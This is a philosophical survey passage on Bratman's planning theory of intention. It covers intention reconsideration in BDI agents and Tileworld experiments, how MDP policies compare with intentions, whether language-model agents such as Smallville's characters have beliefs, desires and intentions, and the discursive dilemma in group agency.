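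The reply from Bratman and colleagues, that real agents need time to calculate, can take the form of an inequality. Let *p* be the probability that deliberating would change the plan, *G* the gain if it does, and *C* the cost of deliberating, which includes anything useful the agent could have done in the meantime. The agent should reconsider only if

*p* × *G* > *C*

Suppose deliberating lowers an agent's utility by 2 units and a change of plan would raise it by 10. If there is a 5% chance that deliberating will change the plan, the expected gain is 0.5 and the agent should carry on. If the chance is 40%, the expected gain is 4 and the agent should reconsider. The break-even point is 20%.

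In a hundred cases like the first, an agent that follows this rule would still miss about five better plans, worth 50 units in total. But an agent that reconsidered every time would spend 200 units to gain those 50.

### Rosie and the picture tube

Bratman and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a faulty screen and brings a new picture tube because it assumes the old one has burnt out. When it arrives, it finds another option that conflicts with its plan. An agent is "cautious" if it reconsiders its plan in such a case and "bold" if it carries on.

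| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | reconsiders, and turns it up | Yes, because this is far cheaper than a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | reconsiders, and repairs it | No, because repair is only slightly better and the comparison takes time |
| The old tube is repairable but will soon fail again | reconsiders, and replaces it as planned | No, because nothing changes |
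| There is a spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | carries on | Yes |
| There is a slightly better spare, and comparing the two is easy | carries on | No |
| There is a slightly better spare, but comparing the two would delay important work | carries on | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie uses a tube that it would have rejected if it had stopped to think. A designer has no reason to correct this, because the better tube would not have been worth the extra thinking.

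No design can always make the right choice about whether to reconsider a plan. To reconsider only when it was worthwhile, Rosie would have to know the result of deliberating in advance, and it could then make the change without deliberating. But a designer can decide which mistakes matter more. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there is an alternative to using a new one, even though it will sometimes waste time on a tube that is too old to save. If spare tubes are all much alike, Rosie should ignore the other spares, even if it occasionally misses a better one. Bratman and colleagues add that an agent might adjust its own filter override, making it harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier after too many missed opportunities.

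### Tileworld

How bold an agent should be therefore depends on its environment. In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated environment in which researchers could vary the conditions and measure the results. As Cariani describes it, an agent moves around a grid where obstacles block some squares and holes appear and disappear at random. Each hole is worth points, which the agent scores by pushing tiles into the hole until it is full. Pollack and Ringuette intended Tileworld as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

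Their agent used the IRMA architecture, and they gave it two ways to choose a hole. The first picked the hole with the most points. The second divided each hole's points by the distance to the hole plus twice the distance from the hole to each tile needed, and picked the hole with the highest result. For example, a 12-point hole that is four steps away and needs one tile, one step from the hole, has a value of 12 / (4 + 2) = 2. A 15-point hole that is six steps away and needs one tile, two steps from the hole, has a value of 15 / (6 + 4) = 1.5, so the second method picks the 12-point hole.

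The filter override compared only points. The agent reconsidered if a new hole was worth more than its current one by a margin the experimenters set. With a margin of 5, an agent on its way to a 12-point hole would ignore a 15-point hole right beside it. If the margin was negative enough, the agent would consider every new hole.

Choosing a hole took only a few additions and a division, so the filter could save little computation in this set-up. Pollack and Ringuette observed that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. The inequality implies the same, because when *C* is close to zero, even a small chance of improvement justifies reconsidering.

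David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied the effect of planning time in their 1991 paper "Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents". They removed the tiles, so an agent scored by reaching a hole, and compared agents that reconsidered their plans at different intervals. The most cautious agent reconsidered after every step, the boldest only after completing its plan, and others after a fixed number of steps. They also varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent and how long the agent took to make a plan.

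Bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because the holes they set out for were usually still there when they arrived, and cautious agents had wasted time checking. When the world changed very fast, a bold agent could spend many steps walking to a hole that no longer existed, so cautious agents did best. Longer planning times also favoured boldness. If making a plan takes as long as two steps, an agent that replans after every step spends two-thirds of its time planning.

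Cariani, who would rather call the bold agents "stubborn", thinks many of these lessons also hold for more sophisticated agents. He objects that the simpler agents reconsider at fixed intervals. An agent heading for a valuable hole has no reason to replan just because four steps have passed, but it does if a much more valuable hole opens nearby.

### Reasoning about whether to reason

The choice between a bold and a cautious agent depends on how fast the world will change, which the designer often doesn't know. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), Schut and Wooldridge let the agent decide when to deliberate as it runs. They combined a BDI agent with a model by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that treats deliberation as an action with its own benefits and drawbacks. The agent compares deliberating with carrying on and does whichever it expects to be better. In their experiments,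 this agent outperformed agents whose level of caution was fixed in advance.

Deciding whether to deliberate is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning, and it also takes time. In the example with a 40% chance of a plan that is better by 10 units, reconsidering gains the agent 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 units on average. If working out these figures uses up 3 units, the agent would have done better to reconsider without estimating, or to carry on with its plan. It could first ask whether the estimate was worth making, but that takes time too. Nor can it get an exact answer without deliberating, since it has no other way to know for certain what deliberation would lead to.

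Metareasoning therefore has to rely on rough estimates. Cariani examines a later Tileworld agent by Schut and colleagues that divides its average distance from all the squares on the board by the number of holes it thinks have appeared since it last deliberated. The agent carries on only if the result is larger than the number of steps to the hole it has chosen. Otherwise it reconsiders. If its hole is six steps away and its average distance from the squares is ten, the agent carries on after one new hole, because 10 is more than 6, but reconsiders after two, because 5 is less.

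This test takes little computation, but it ignores how many points the new holes are worth and how close they are. Cariani also doubts that calling it metareasoning explains much, because the agent is only checking a few facts about its surroundings. He prefers Bratman's idea that people usually keep or reopen their intentions out of habit. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman argues that such cases should be judged by whether the habit has good consequences overall. On this view, a robot can keep or reconsider its plans out of habit, without calculating which to do, though its designer may have to calculate which habits to give it.

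### Cariani's proposal

In 2024, Cariani proposed a general rule for the filter override that is meant to take little enough effort to be practical. The agent compares two options only on "known determinants" of desirability, which are factors that affect how good an option is and that the agent can check with little or no effort. In Tileworld, these include a hole's points and its distance. Cariani had first considered having the agent compare the options' overall desirability, but this is roughly what deliberation does, so the override would save almost no effort.

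An option that conflicts with the plan triggers the override if it is sufficiently better than the current intention in at least one of these factors:

*d*(alternative) − *d*(current) > *τ*

Here *d* is the value of an option on one factor and *τ* is the threshold for that factor. The current intention and the alternative must be possible answers to the same question, such as which hole to fill next. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case where the agent considers only points.

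Suppose an agent is six steps from a 4-point hole. Its thresholds for deliberating are 2 points and 4 steps, and when it deliberates, it compares points per step. A 7-point hole then appears twelve steps away. The 3 extra points exceed the threshold, so the agent deliberates. The old hole offers about 0.67 points per step and the new one about 0.58, so the agent keeps its plan. The deliberation was wasted, but any test that takes less computation than deliberation will sometimes trigger it needlessly.

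Now suppose the new hole is worth 5 points and three steps away. It is only 1 point better and three steps nearer, so neither difference exceeds its threshold. The agent keeps heading for the old hole, even though the new one offers about 1.67 points per step, more than twice the old hole's rate. Because the rule checks each factor separately, it can miss an option that is somewhat better in several ways.

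Cariani's account lets the designer repair this by adding more factors. For an agent that only needs to reach a certain total, a small hole nearby may be enough, so he suggests adding progress towards the total as a factor. Points per step could also become a factor, and the agent would then notice the 5-point hole. But this agent compares points per step when it deliberates, so the override would repeat the deliberation. How well the rule works depends on finding factors that take little computation to check and still predict what deliberation would favour. Cariani calls for testing the rule in simulations but has not done so.

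He also allows the agent to learn the factors indirectly. It could keep a rough model of its own preferences, much as some methods for explaining AI systems use a simple model to approximate a complicated one. The agent would use the rough model to decide whether to reconsider and its full preferences to decide what to do. This would help an agent whose preferences aren't a list of separate factors, but the rough model would have to be accurate about the cases that matter.

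### Policies and intentions

Rao and Georgeff (1995) cited Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, along with Bratman's book, for the claim that beliefs, desires and intentions are critical to good performance when deliberation is limited. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they compared BDI agents only with one another. They could show which degree of commitment was best, but not how any of the agents compared with an ideal agent. Simari and Parsons set out to make that comparison in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* (2004).

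They used a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard mathematical model of decisions whose results are uncertain. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state, and the reward for each action in each state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. Later rewards usually count for less.

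The solution to a Markov decision process is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. An optimal policy assigns the actions with the highest expected reward over time. Once an agent has such a policy, it only has to identify its current state and look up the action. If a lift breaks down, the policy already includes an action for that state. The agent doesn't need to filter options or decide when to reconsider.

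The policy is hard to compute. In the simplified Tileworld, a state consists of the positions of the agent and every hole. An *n* × *n* grid has *n*² possible positions for the agent, and each square may or may not contain a hole, so there are *n*² × 2^(*n*²) states. A 3 × 3 grid has 4,608 states, a 5 × 5 grid has about 839 million, and a 10 × 10 grid has about 10^32. According to Simari and Parsons, the largest grid that computers of the time could solve exactly was 4 × 4 or 5 × 5.

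For larger grids, they simplified the problem. Some of their MDP agents considered only the nearest one, two or three holes. Another combined the solutions for four overlapping 4 × 4 grids into a 7 × 7 window around the agent. These approximations did better than a BDI agent on a 7 × 7 grid but worse on a 20 × 20 grid. Simari and Parsons, in *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model* (2011), also report that the MDP did better in small worlds but not in ones too large to solve exactly.

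This is some evidence that commitment is useful when an agent can't compute the best policy. But the BDI agent beat particular approximations from 2004, and approximations have improved since. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at Go, which has far more positions than a 20 × 20 Tileworld has states. AlphaGo combined learned estimates of good moves with a search before each move. This approach suits Go better than an office, because the rules of Go are fixed and the board doesn't change while a player thinks.

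Simari and Parsons (2006) also examined how intentions relate to policies, in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*. There, an intention is a state the agent has committed to bringing about, and an "i-plan" is a sequence of actions for reaching it. An i-plan corresponds to one path through a policy. To extract it, one starts from the agent's current state, follows the policy assuming each action has its most likely result, and stops at a state that is better than those around it. That state is the intention, and the actions along the way are the i-plan.

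The delivery robot's i-plan might be to go to the west lift, ride to the fourth floor and turn left. If the lift stops on the third floor by mistake, turning left would take the robot to the wrong room, and the i-plan contains no action for this situation, whereas the policy does. A collection of i-plans can be turned into a policy by assigning "do nothing" to every state that none of them covers, though Simari and Parsons admit that this policy would not be very good.

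They also prove that a BDI agent's i-plan will match the optimal policy at every step of its planned path if the agent chooses the best intention, chooses the best i-plan for it, and breaks ties in the same way as the policy. The first condition is the hardest to meet. A BDI agent normally chooses an intention before it works out the means, but to know which intention is best, it would need to know what resources each one would take to achieve and how likely it is to succeed. The agent could therefore match the optimal policy only by doing much of the computation that intentions are supposed to save.

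*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, challenges Bratman's claims about people using reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its choices by comparing their results with what it expected. Bratman claims that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it moves a person from thinking about ends to thinking about means. But a reinforcement learning agent can learn that an end is less valuable than it expected while still pursuing it. This makes a strict sequence from ends to means look too simple, though a person can also learn about an end while pursuing it and still treat the question of whether to pursue it as settled for now.

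The correspondence between i-plans and policies shows that steady, goal-directed behaviour is not enough to establish that an agent has intentions in Bratman's sense. A robot with a policy may go straight to the west lift every day, but it would turn around at once if the east lift became slightly better, because nothing in it resists a change of course. An observer could still describe the robot as intending to take the west lift, and an interpretationist might accept that description. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops numerical measures of agency and intention for agents that act in MDPs, to help assess responsibility when such a system causes unintended harm. Measures like these concern what an agent's behaviour is aimed at, not whether a stored commitment limits its later reasoning.

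So the decision theorist is right that an ideal agent in a fully described world needs no intentions, and Bratman's theory never said it did. But even a robot with a policy relies on something it settled earlier, because the policy is a plan in the abstract sense and the robot keeps using it without recomputing it. If someone reprograms the lifts, the probabilities behind the policy will be wrong. The robot or its designer then has to decide whether a new policy would be worth the computation, and the same inequality applies to that decision.

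### Faster hardware

For a task of fixed size, faster hardware weakens the case for sticking to plans. If computers become ten times faster, the loss from deliberating in the original example might fall from 2 to 0.2. The break-even chance of finding a better plan would then fall from 20% to 2%, so a 5% chance would justify reconsidering.

Many tasks, however, grow faster than computers improve. Adding one row and one column to a 5 × 5 Tileworld multiplies the number of states by about 2,900, so a computer that could only just solve the smaller grid would need to be thousands of times faster to solve the larger one by the same method. The agent's speed relative to the world around it also matters, which is why Kinny and Georgeff measured the world's rate of change relative to the agent's speed. A faster processor gives a trading program little extra time to plan if its competitors buy the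 same one.

Other tasks have no fixed set of states to compute. Cariani's examples are choosing when to change the subject in a conversation and finishing a half-written script. A faster machine can consider more ways to continue the script, but there are always others it hasn't considered. To write the third act, it has to settle what happens in the second, and if it reopens that question with every new idea, it may have to rewrite everything that follows.

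A faster machine still has to coordinate with others. Suppose a laboratory technician has to decide at eleven whether to leave her work and meet the delivery robot at noon. If the robot will do whatever is best at noon, she has to predict every request it might receive in the next hour and how it would rank them. If it has adopted a plan to meet her and will drop it only for an emergency, she only has to judge how likely an emergency is. The plan makes the robot easier to predict for someone who lacks its information and computing power.

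A decision theorist can reply that a good enough calculation would include the technician's wasted trip and her reluctance to rely on the robot again. The robot would then turn down some requests because of what it had told her, without any special state called an intention. But it would need a record of what it had arranged to do, and it would have to give that record enough weight to rule out most later options. Such a record is very close to what IRMA stores as an intention.

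## Can a system without a human mind have beliefs, desires and intentions?

Suppose the delivery robot stores a record that it will meet the technician at noon, and this record leads it to turn down most other requests. An intention would play the same role in a person. Whether the robot also has an intention depends on whether playing that role is enough to make the record an intention.

One way to extend mental terms beyond humans is to describe each state by its role, leaving out neurons, feelings and anything else that only some creatures have, and then to ask whether something in the new system fills that role. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, defines belief and desire in this way, as representing how things are and how they are to be. Bratman's theory supplies a similar description of intention, so the translation looks roughly like this:

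| State | What forms or changes it | What it does | Signs that it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | perception, memory, inference | guides different actions depending on what the agent wants | the agent carries on as before despite clear evidence that things have changed |
| Desire | needs, training, instructions, other desires | favours whatever would bring about a certain outcome, and competes with other desires | when the usual action stops working, the agent tries nothing else |
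| Intention | a choice among options, even equally good ones | prompts a search for means, rules out conflicting options, controls conduct when the time comes | the agent compares all its options afresh at every step, or never works out the means |

Of the three attitudes, intention is the easiest to misdescribe when the model is applied to AI systems. Agiollo and Omicini describe intentions as what an agent actually pursues with its actions, but this would also fit the strongest desire of an agent that never commits itself to anything. Tim Miller, whom List quotes, maps the model onto classical AI planning by matching beliefs to the program's model of its environment, desires to its goals, and intentions to the intermediate states on the way to a goal. The matches for belief and desire are reasonable, but the match for intention leaves out commitment, since a route finder also computes intermediate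 points without being committed to any of them.

Functionalism does not by itself determine how detailed a role description should be, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *AI Wellbeing*. David Lewis took the roles from platitudes about the mind, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. The table gives a description of this kind, which a machine could satisfy. Psychofunctionalists instead take the roles from a scientific theory of human cognition, so a machine that remembers or reasons differently from people may turn out to have no beliefs. Critics call this chauvinism. Psychofunctionalism is also little help in finding out which features of human psychology planning requires, because it assumes so many of them from the start.

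### Prediction as the test

Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), distinguished three ways to predict what a system will do. An observer who takes the physical stance works from the system's material and the laws of physics. One who takes the design stance relies on what the system was built to do. One who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and expects it to act on them. Someone who takes this last stance and sees the delivery robot approach a broken lift could predict that it will try the ramp, without having seen its code.

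Dennett defines an intentional system as one for which attributing beliefs and desires yields many useful predictions. On his view, there is no further question of whether the system really has beliefs. The predictions can fail, so whether a system has beliefs is not a matter of taste.

But an observer may have predicted the robot well without knowing why the method worked. Suppose the robot has always delivered to the same laboratory because it follows a fixed timetable. An observer who explained its trips by a desire to get parcels to the laboratory will wrongly expect it to go to the new location when the laboratory moves. Dennett can reply that a good ascription must also predict behaviour in such cases. But to judge in advance whether it will, the observer needs some idea of what inside the robot produces its behaviour.

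List keeps Dennett's method but treats the intentional stance's success in explaining a system as evidence that the system is an agent, not as what makes it one. The evidence is especially strong if no other explanation will do. He compares this to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but is not itself the ability to drive. Physicists likewise infer that gravity is real from how well it explains the motion of bodies.

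List argues that one system can have true descriptions at several levels, in response to the objection that an AI system is only an algorithm and talk of its goals is at best a convenient fiction. People consist of cells that have no beliefs about elections, yet an account of their neurons would poorly explain why they voted as they did.

He also offers a test for which level contains the cause. A state makes the relevant difference to an action if the system would not have acted without that state, and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. The robot's goal of delivering the parcel passes if the robot would have stayed in its dock without the goal, and would still have set out with it on a slightly different morning. The exact pattern of voltages in its processor fails, because many other patterns would have produced the same trip.

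Large language models raise a further doubt, since they may answer the same question differently when a user rephrases it. Critics have called them "stochastic parrots" that only respond to words with other likely words. List relies on Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's argument that accurate internal representations of the world might help a model predict text, so whether it has beliefs is largely an empirical question. Researchers have found what look like representations of places and dates inside such models.

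Dennett seems to have become less content with prediction alone. According to *Desire homuncularism*, the abstract of a talk on his later work, he suggested in 2017 that genuine minds need a different architecture from the one he had earlier assumed. Their parts must have simpler forms of caring and agency. Today's computer chips are not obviously made of such parts.

### Representations that have to fit together

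Dennett's approach makes coherence part of the test for having beliefs and desires, because an observer can make sense of behaviour by ascribing them only if the behaviour is coherent. Philosophers who look for real representations inside a system have no such guarantee, because they identify representations one by one and the system might contain a hundred goals that constantly defeat one another.

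In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, a 2026 summary, Shea therefore argues that realists should add a coherence requirement. Agents characteristically have mechanisms that keep their representations and goals coherent, and they actually show some coherence. His example is a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' respect. If he holds back one moment to protect his reputation and gorges himself the next, he may end up with neither a good meal nor a good reputation. He needs a fairly stable way of trading one goal off against the other.

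Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree and doesn't require perfect consistency, which humans don't have either. He thinks the need for coherence grows with ability, because a system with more ways to pursue its goals also has more ways to undermine one action with another. Engineers therefore have to give it some means of avoiding this, through its architecture or its training. Shea argues that realists who leave out coherence have left out something important about agency, but he doesn't claim that realism is right.

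This brings the debate closer to Bratman's account, since one purpose of intentions is to keep an agent from undermining itself. IRMA's compatibility filter is a coherence mechanism in Shea's sense, but others are possible. An agent that scored every option by the same fixed formula would also trade off its goals consistently, without needing to commit itself to anything.

### Must an agent be conscious?

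Some philosophers think that describing mental states only by their role leaves out something essential. On the hedonic theory of desire, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true, so a system that cannot feel anything has no desires, however well it pursues its goals. Eric Schwitzgebel is less strict about belief. He thinks a belief consists of dispositions to act, to think and to have certain experiences, so a system with only the first two kinds would be a borderline believer.

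Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief and desire do not include this requirement, and they think those theories are right to leave it out. If intelligent aliens arrived on Earth, people could learn what the aliens believed and wanted while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. A person might also act purely from duty and take no pleasure in it.

It is also unclear whether experience would change how an agent plans. Two robots that stored the same goals, made the same preparations and refused the same requests would keep appointments equally well, even if only one of them felt anything. Someone who insists that desire requires feeling can call the unfeeling robot's state a substitute for desire, but the planning theory would still have to explain what that substitute does.

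### Do language-model agents have beliefs and desires?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that an existing kind of language-model agent has beliefs and desires on most of the leading theories of mind. They do not defend a single theory.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 with 25 characters. Each character starts with an English description of its job, relationships and goals. As the character moves around, the program records its observations in a memory file. A language model scores the memories for importance, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One character began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited other residents, asked them what they would like to do and used their suggestions.

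Robert Stalnaker's theory defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief were true. The party planner's conduct fits these definitions, since inviting people is a good way to bring about a party if they receive the invitations and can come. An interpretationist also concludes that the character has beliefs and desires, because without the goal of a party, nothing would connect its many conversations.

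Jerry Fodor's representational theory also requires the system to have internal states that have meaning, cause behaviour and mostly work as common sense expects beliefs and desires to. Smallville seems to provide these states in an unusually visible form, because the file contains sentences about what the character has seen and what it wants, and changing a sentence can change what the character does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the character has a language of thought, and that it is English.

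The conclusion is right that the file influences the agent, but it takes the file's meaning for granted. A programmer could make an agent store the opposite of every task it receives and reverse each entry when reading it. An entry would read "cancel the party" and the agent would send out invitations. The entry would then function as a desire to hold the party, even though an English reader would take it to mean the opposite. To find out what an agent wants, one has to examine how the whole system uses its files. The argument can still hold with this correction, because the agents in Smallville, as Park and colleagues built it, do seem to use the sentences according to their ordinary meaning.

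### Butlin's objection

Patrick Butlin answered Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in "The agency in language agents". In the abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, he first raises a doubt about whether language agents are agents at all, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. But according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides on the dispute, he accepts that Smallville's characters are agents and objects only to the claim that they have desires.

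Butlin's test for agency is sensitivity to instrumental value. A system passes if information about its goals changes it, making it more likely to do things that serve those goals over several steps. He had used this idea in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) to argue that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while those trained only to match given outputs to inputs, such as image classifiers, are not. Smallville's characters pass because their memories and reflections help them select useful actions, while a plain chatbot is a borderline case.

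Butlin argues that desire takes more than this, using a character invented by Warren Quinn. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on any radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about having the radios on. The state combines with his beliefs to produce action, as a desire would, yet it seems to give him no reason to act. Smithies and Weiss think the missing element is feeling, because he is not disposed to feel attracted to turning on radios. Butlin instead points to the state's role, which is much more limited than that of an ordinary human desire.

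He adds two conditions. First, the process that selects actions must be practical reasoning, which counts as succeeding or failing depending on whether the actions serve the agent's objectives. It is unclear whether language models meet this condition, since their basic training is in predicting text, though they may have learned to reason about goals in the process. Second, an agent must acquire and change its desires through processes that tend to make them fit together. Humans do this when frustration leads them to give up an aim, or when they reflect on a desire and reject it. Smallville's characters don't, because their designers fixed their goals and they don't revise them when they reflect on their memories.

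So the objection is only that these particular agents probably lack desires. A later agent that could revise its own goals might have them. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, are more sceptical of language models. They deny that these models are agents, partly because the models generate no norms or goals of their own.

Butlin requires that desires arise by a process that makes them fit the agent's other aims. Hunger seems to be a counterexample, since it does not arise this way and yet hungry people seem to want food. Butlin argued in 2017 that hunger is a basic drive, not a desire, which makes his position consistent but means he uses "desire" more narrowly than List does. A delivery robot whose owner fixed all its goals has desires in List's sense, and it can look for lifts and keep appointments to achieve them. Radioman, too, could plan a tour of every electrical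 shop in town. Butlin's extra conditions matter most to whether a goal gives the agent a reason to act, or whether achieving it makes the agent better off. The coherence he asks for also matters for planning because, as Shea points out, an agent with badly matched goals will keep obstructing its own plans.

### The thermostat

A thermostat has a metal strip that bends as the room warms, representing the current temperature, and a dial that represents the target temperature. Together they switch the heating on and off. If that is enough for a belief and a desire, we learn little by finding that an AI system has them too.

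According to Dennett, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain him, a system has beliefs only if ascribing them explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A thermostat, for example, can be explained without beliefs. But on this view, whether a system has beliefs depends on which other explanations are available. A being that could calculate human behaviour from physics would not need to ascribe beliefs to people, and it would be odd if its existence meant that people no longer had them. Dennett replied that such a being would miss real patterns.

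The descriptions of the roles that beliefs and desires play are enough to exclude the thermostat. A belief guides different actions when combined with different desires, but the thermostat's metal strip only switches the heating on or off. If someone puts a lamp beside it, the strip bends, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, and the thermostat has no other information with which to correct the error. If the boiler fails, the thermostat has no other way to heat the room.

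O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, draws a similar line using an imaginary bee that keeps flying at a barrier between it and some nectar, despite abundant evidence that it can't get through. To count as an intentional agent, the bee would need to revise its information and have something like a desire that weakens when the nectar is out of reach. O'Brien also requires that an agent have some independence from goals supplied by biology or a designer, and that the agent itself be in control. She imagines a computer that has an 80% chance of suppressing a goal its designer gave it. The designer no longer determines what happens, but it isn't clear that the computer controls a random event inside it.

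Such conditions do not set a sharp boundary. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place systems on a spectrum of complexity, with simple sensors near microbes, self-driving cars further along, and language-model agents quite close to adult humans. Their placement of language-model agents is debatable, but the spectrum is enough to answer the objection that anyone who attributes beliefs to a sophisticated robot must also attribute them to a thermostat. They add a separate condition to exclude puppets, whose every movement depends on a puppeteer's thoughts about that movement, and they would exclude companies for the same reason.

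### Cats and jays

O'Brien describes a hungry cat stalking a pigeon. When a large dog approaches, the cat retreats to lie in the sun and watches to see whether the dog will leave. The cat responds to new information, pursues food flexibly and lets fear override hunger. O'Brien supposes that it does all this without recognising that it has several options or deciding between them. She compares it with a child who reaches for an apple, realises that it belongs to a friend and decides to leave it. Unlike the cat, the child can treat something as a reason and criticise her own conduct. O'Brien still sees good grounds for counting both as intentional agents.

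Bratman distinguishes agents that pursue goals in light of how they represent the world from agents that also plan. He thinks many animals are agents of the first kind but doubts that they plan. If he is right, these animals have beliefs and desires but no intentions. A cat waiting in the sun, for example, may want a pigeon without having settled on catching it later.

Some animals prepare for the future. In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues shut western scrub-jays in two compartments on alternate mornings, giving them breakfast in one and nothing in the other. When the birds unexpectedly received nuts to store one evening, they stored more in the compartment where there had been no breakfast. Present hunger does not easily explain this. But a desire for food the next day and a belief about where it will be scarce could explain it without any commitment that keeps the bird from reconsidering,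 so the experiment is better evidence of foresight than of planning in Bratman's sense.

### Evidence for an intention

The arguments about AI systems leave a similar gap. Stalnaker's definitions and Fodor's conditions mention only belief and desire. List's example is an intention to vote "yes" that makes someone raise an arm at a meeting, but a strong enough desire to vote "yes" could pass the same causal test. In a 2023 article on reinforcement learning, Butlin argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may act for reasons. But such a system can search again before every move and keep nothing from the previous search.

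Persistence alone would not be enough for intention. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an online essay, links success in long projects to behaviour that looks like wanting, but that concerns desire rather than intention. Many thermostats keep the heating on until the room is slightly warmer than the target, so that they don't switch on and off every few seconds. This gives them a little resistance to changing course, but they still have no options to rule out and no means to work out.

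Dennett's method could nevertheless support ascribing an intention to the delivery robot. Suppose two observers try to predict what it will do. The first ascribes only beliefs and desires, and expects the robot to turn back for the archivist's boxes as soon as that job becomes slightly more valuable than the parcel. The second also ascribes an intention to deliver the parcel, and expects the robot to carry on, look for a lift, and refuse a third job that would clash with the delivery. If the second observer's predictions are better across many such cases, and what the robot would lose by turning back does not explain why, its behaviour is evidence of an intention. A realist would want to change the robot's stored plan without changing its goals, and see whether its refusals changed too.

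Persistence matters more for intention than for belief or desire. A belief that lasts a second can guide an action in that second, but an intention to do something next week is of little use if it disappears overnight. Perrier and Bennett, in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025), argue that language-model agents have defects that undermine their continuity, persistence and consistency. They recommend measuring these properties before, during and after deployment. Their doubts are about agency in general, but they apply most strongly to intention.

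Smallville's characters have written plans, but a plan is an intention in Bratman's sense only if it stops the language model from considering some alternatives that it would otherwise have taken seriously. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe such agents as functioning as though they had beliefs and desires, and then making and updating plans to pursue those desires. The teaching slides on the dispute describe a program that prompts the language model at every time step for the character's next action. The day's plan is one of several texts that can inform the answer. A character may follow the plan all day because the model keeps selecting it as the most sensible thing to do, and an agent without intentions would follow a good plan in the same way.

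## How can an organisation hold beliefs and goals of its own?

A newspaper may report that a company believes demand is growing and wants to build a second factory. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that such a report can be literally true. They use the term "group agents" for organised collectives that count as intentional agents in their own right, such as companies, courts, churches, political parties and universities. A group agent's beliefs and goals may differ from those of its members.

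List and Pettit start from a general account of agency. As Pauer-Studer explains in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, they require an agent to have representational states (beliefs), motivational states (desires) and a capacity to process the two and act on them. They count any system that meets these conditions as an agent.

They introduce the conditions with a simple robot that moves around a table with metal cylinders on it. When a cylinder is on its side, the robot goes over and sets it upright. If someone knocks the cylinder over again, the robot comes back. One of the robot's states tracks where the cylinders are, another keeps it working until they are upright, and a mechanism turns the two into movement. The conditions do not mention intentions, and the robot may simply deal with whichever cylinder it detects next.

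The robot can fail by registering a fallen cylinder as upright, by registering it as both fallen and upright, or by registering it correctly and then rolling away from it. List and Pettit therefore expect an agent's attitudes to match the facts, be consistent with one another and lead to suitable action, at least most of the time. For organisations, consistency is the hardest of these to achieve.

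According to Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023), group agency requires people to pursue shared goals together across varied scenarios. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) uses an example from the psychologist Michael Tomasello in which people run to the same shelter during a storm. Each wants to stay dry, but they have no shared goal, so they are not a group agent. A company can be one. If its board records that demand for a product is sufficient, the purchasing staff order materials and the sales staff sign contracts. If a supplier goes bankrupt, someone looks for another. The board's recorded judgement guides what the company does, much as the robot's information about the table guides its arm.

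### Three directors vote

The obvious way for a board to reach a judgement is by majority vote. Suppose three directors are considering a new product. They agree that the company should launch it if and only if demand is sufficient and the plant can meet it.

| Director | Demand is sufficient | The plant can supply it | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
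| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 2 to 1 |

The majority judgements are inconsistent even though each director's own judgements are consistent. If the company adopted all the majority judgements, it would hold that both requirements for a launch were met but that it should not launch. It could not then give an investor a coherent reason for holding back.

Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described this pattern in courts, where lawyers call it the doctrinal paradox. A defendant is liable for breach of contract if he was obliged not to do something and did it. Two of three judges may find that he had the obligation, and two may find that he did the act, while only one finds both and so holds him liable. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, generalised the problem as the "discursive dilemma". He argues that any group that openly adopts purposes will face it,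 and that such a group has to make its collective judgements consistent instead of relying on each member's consistency.

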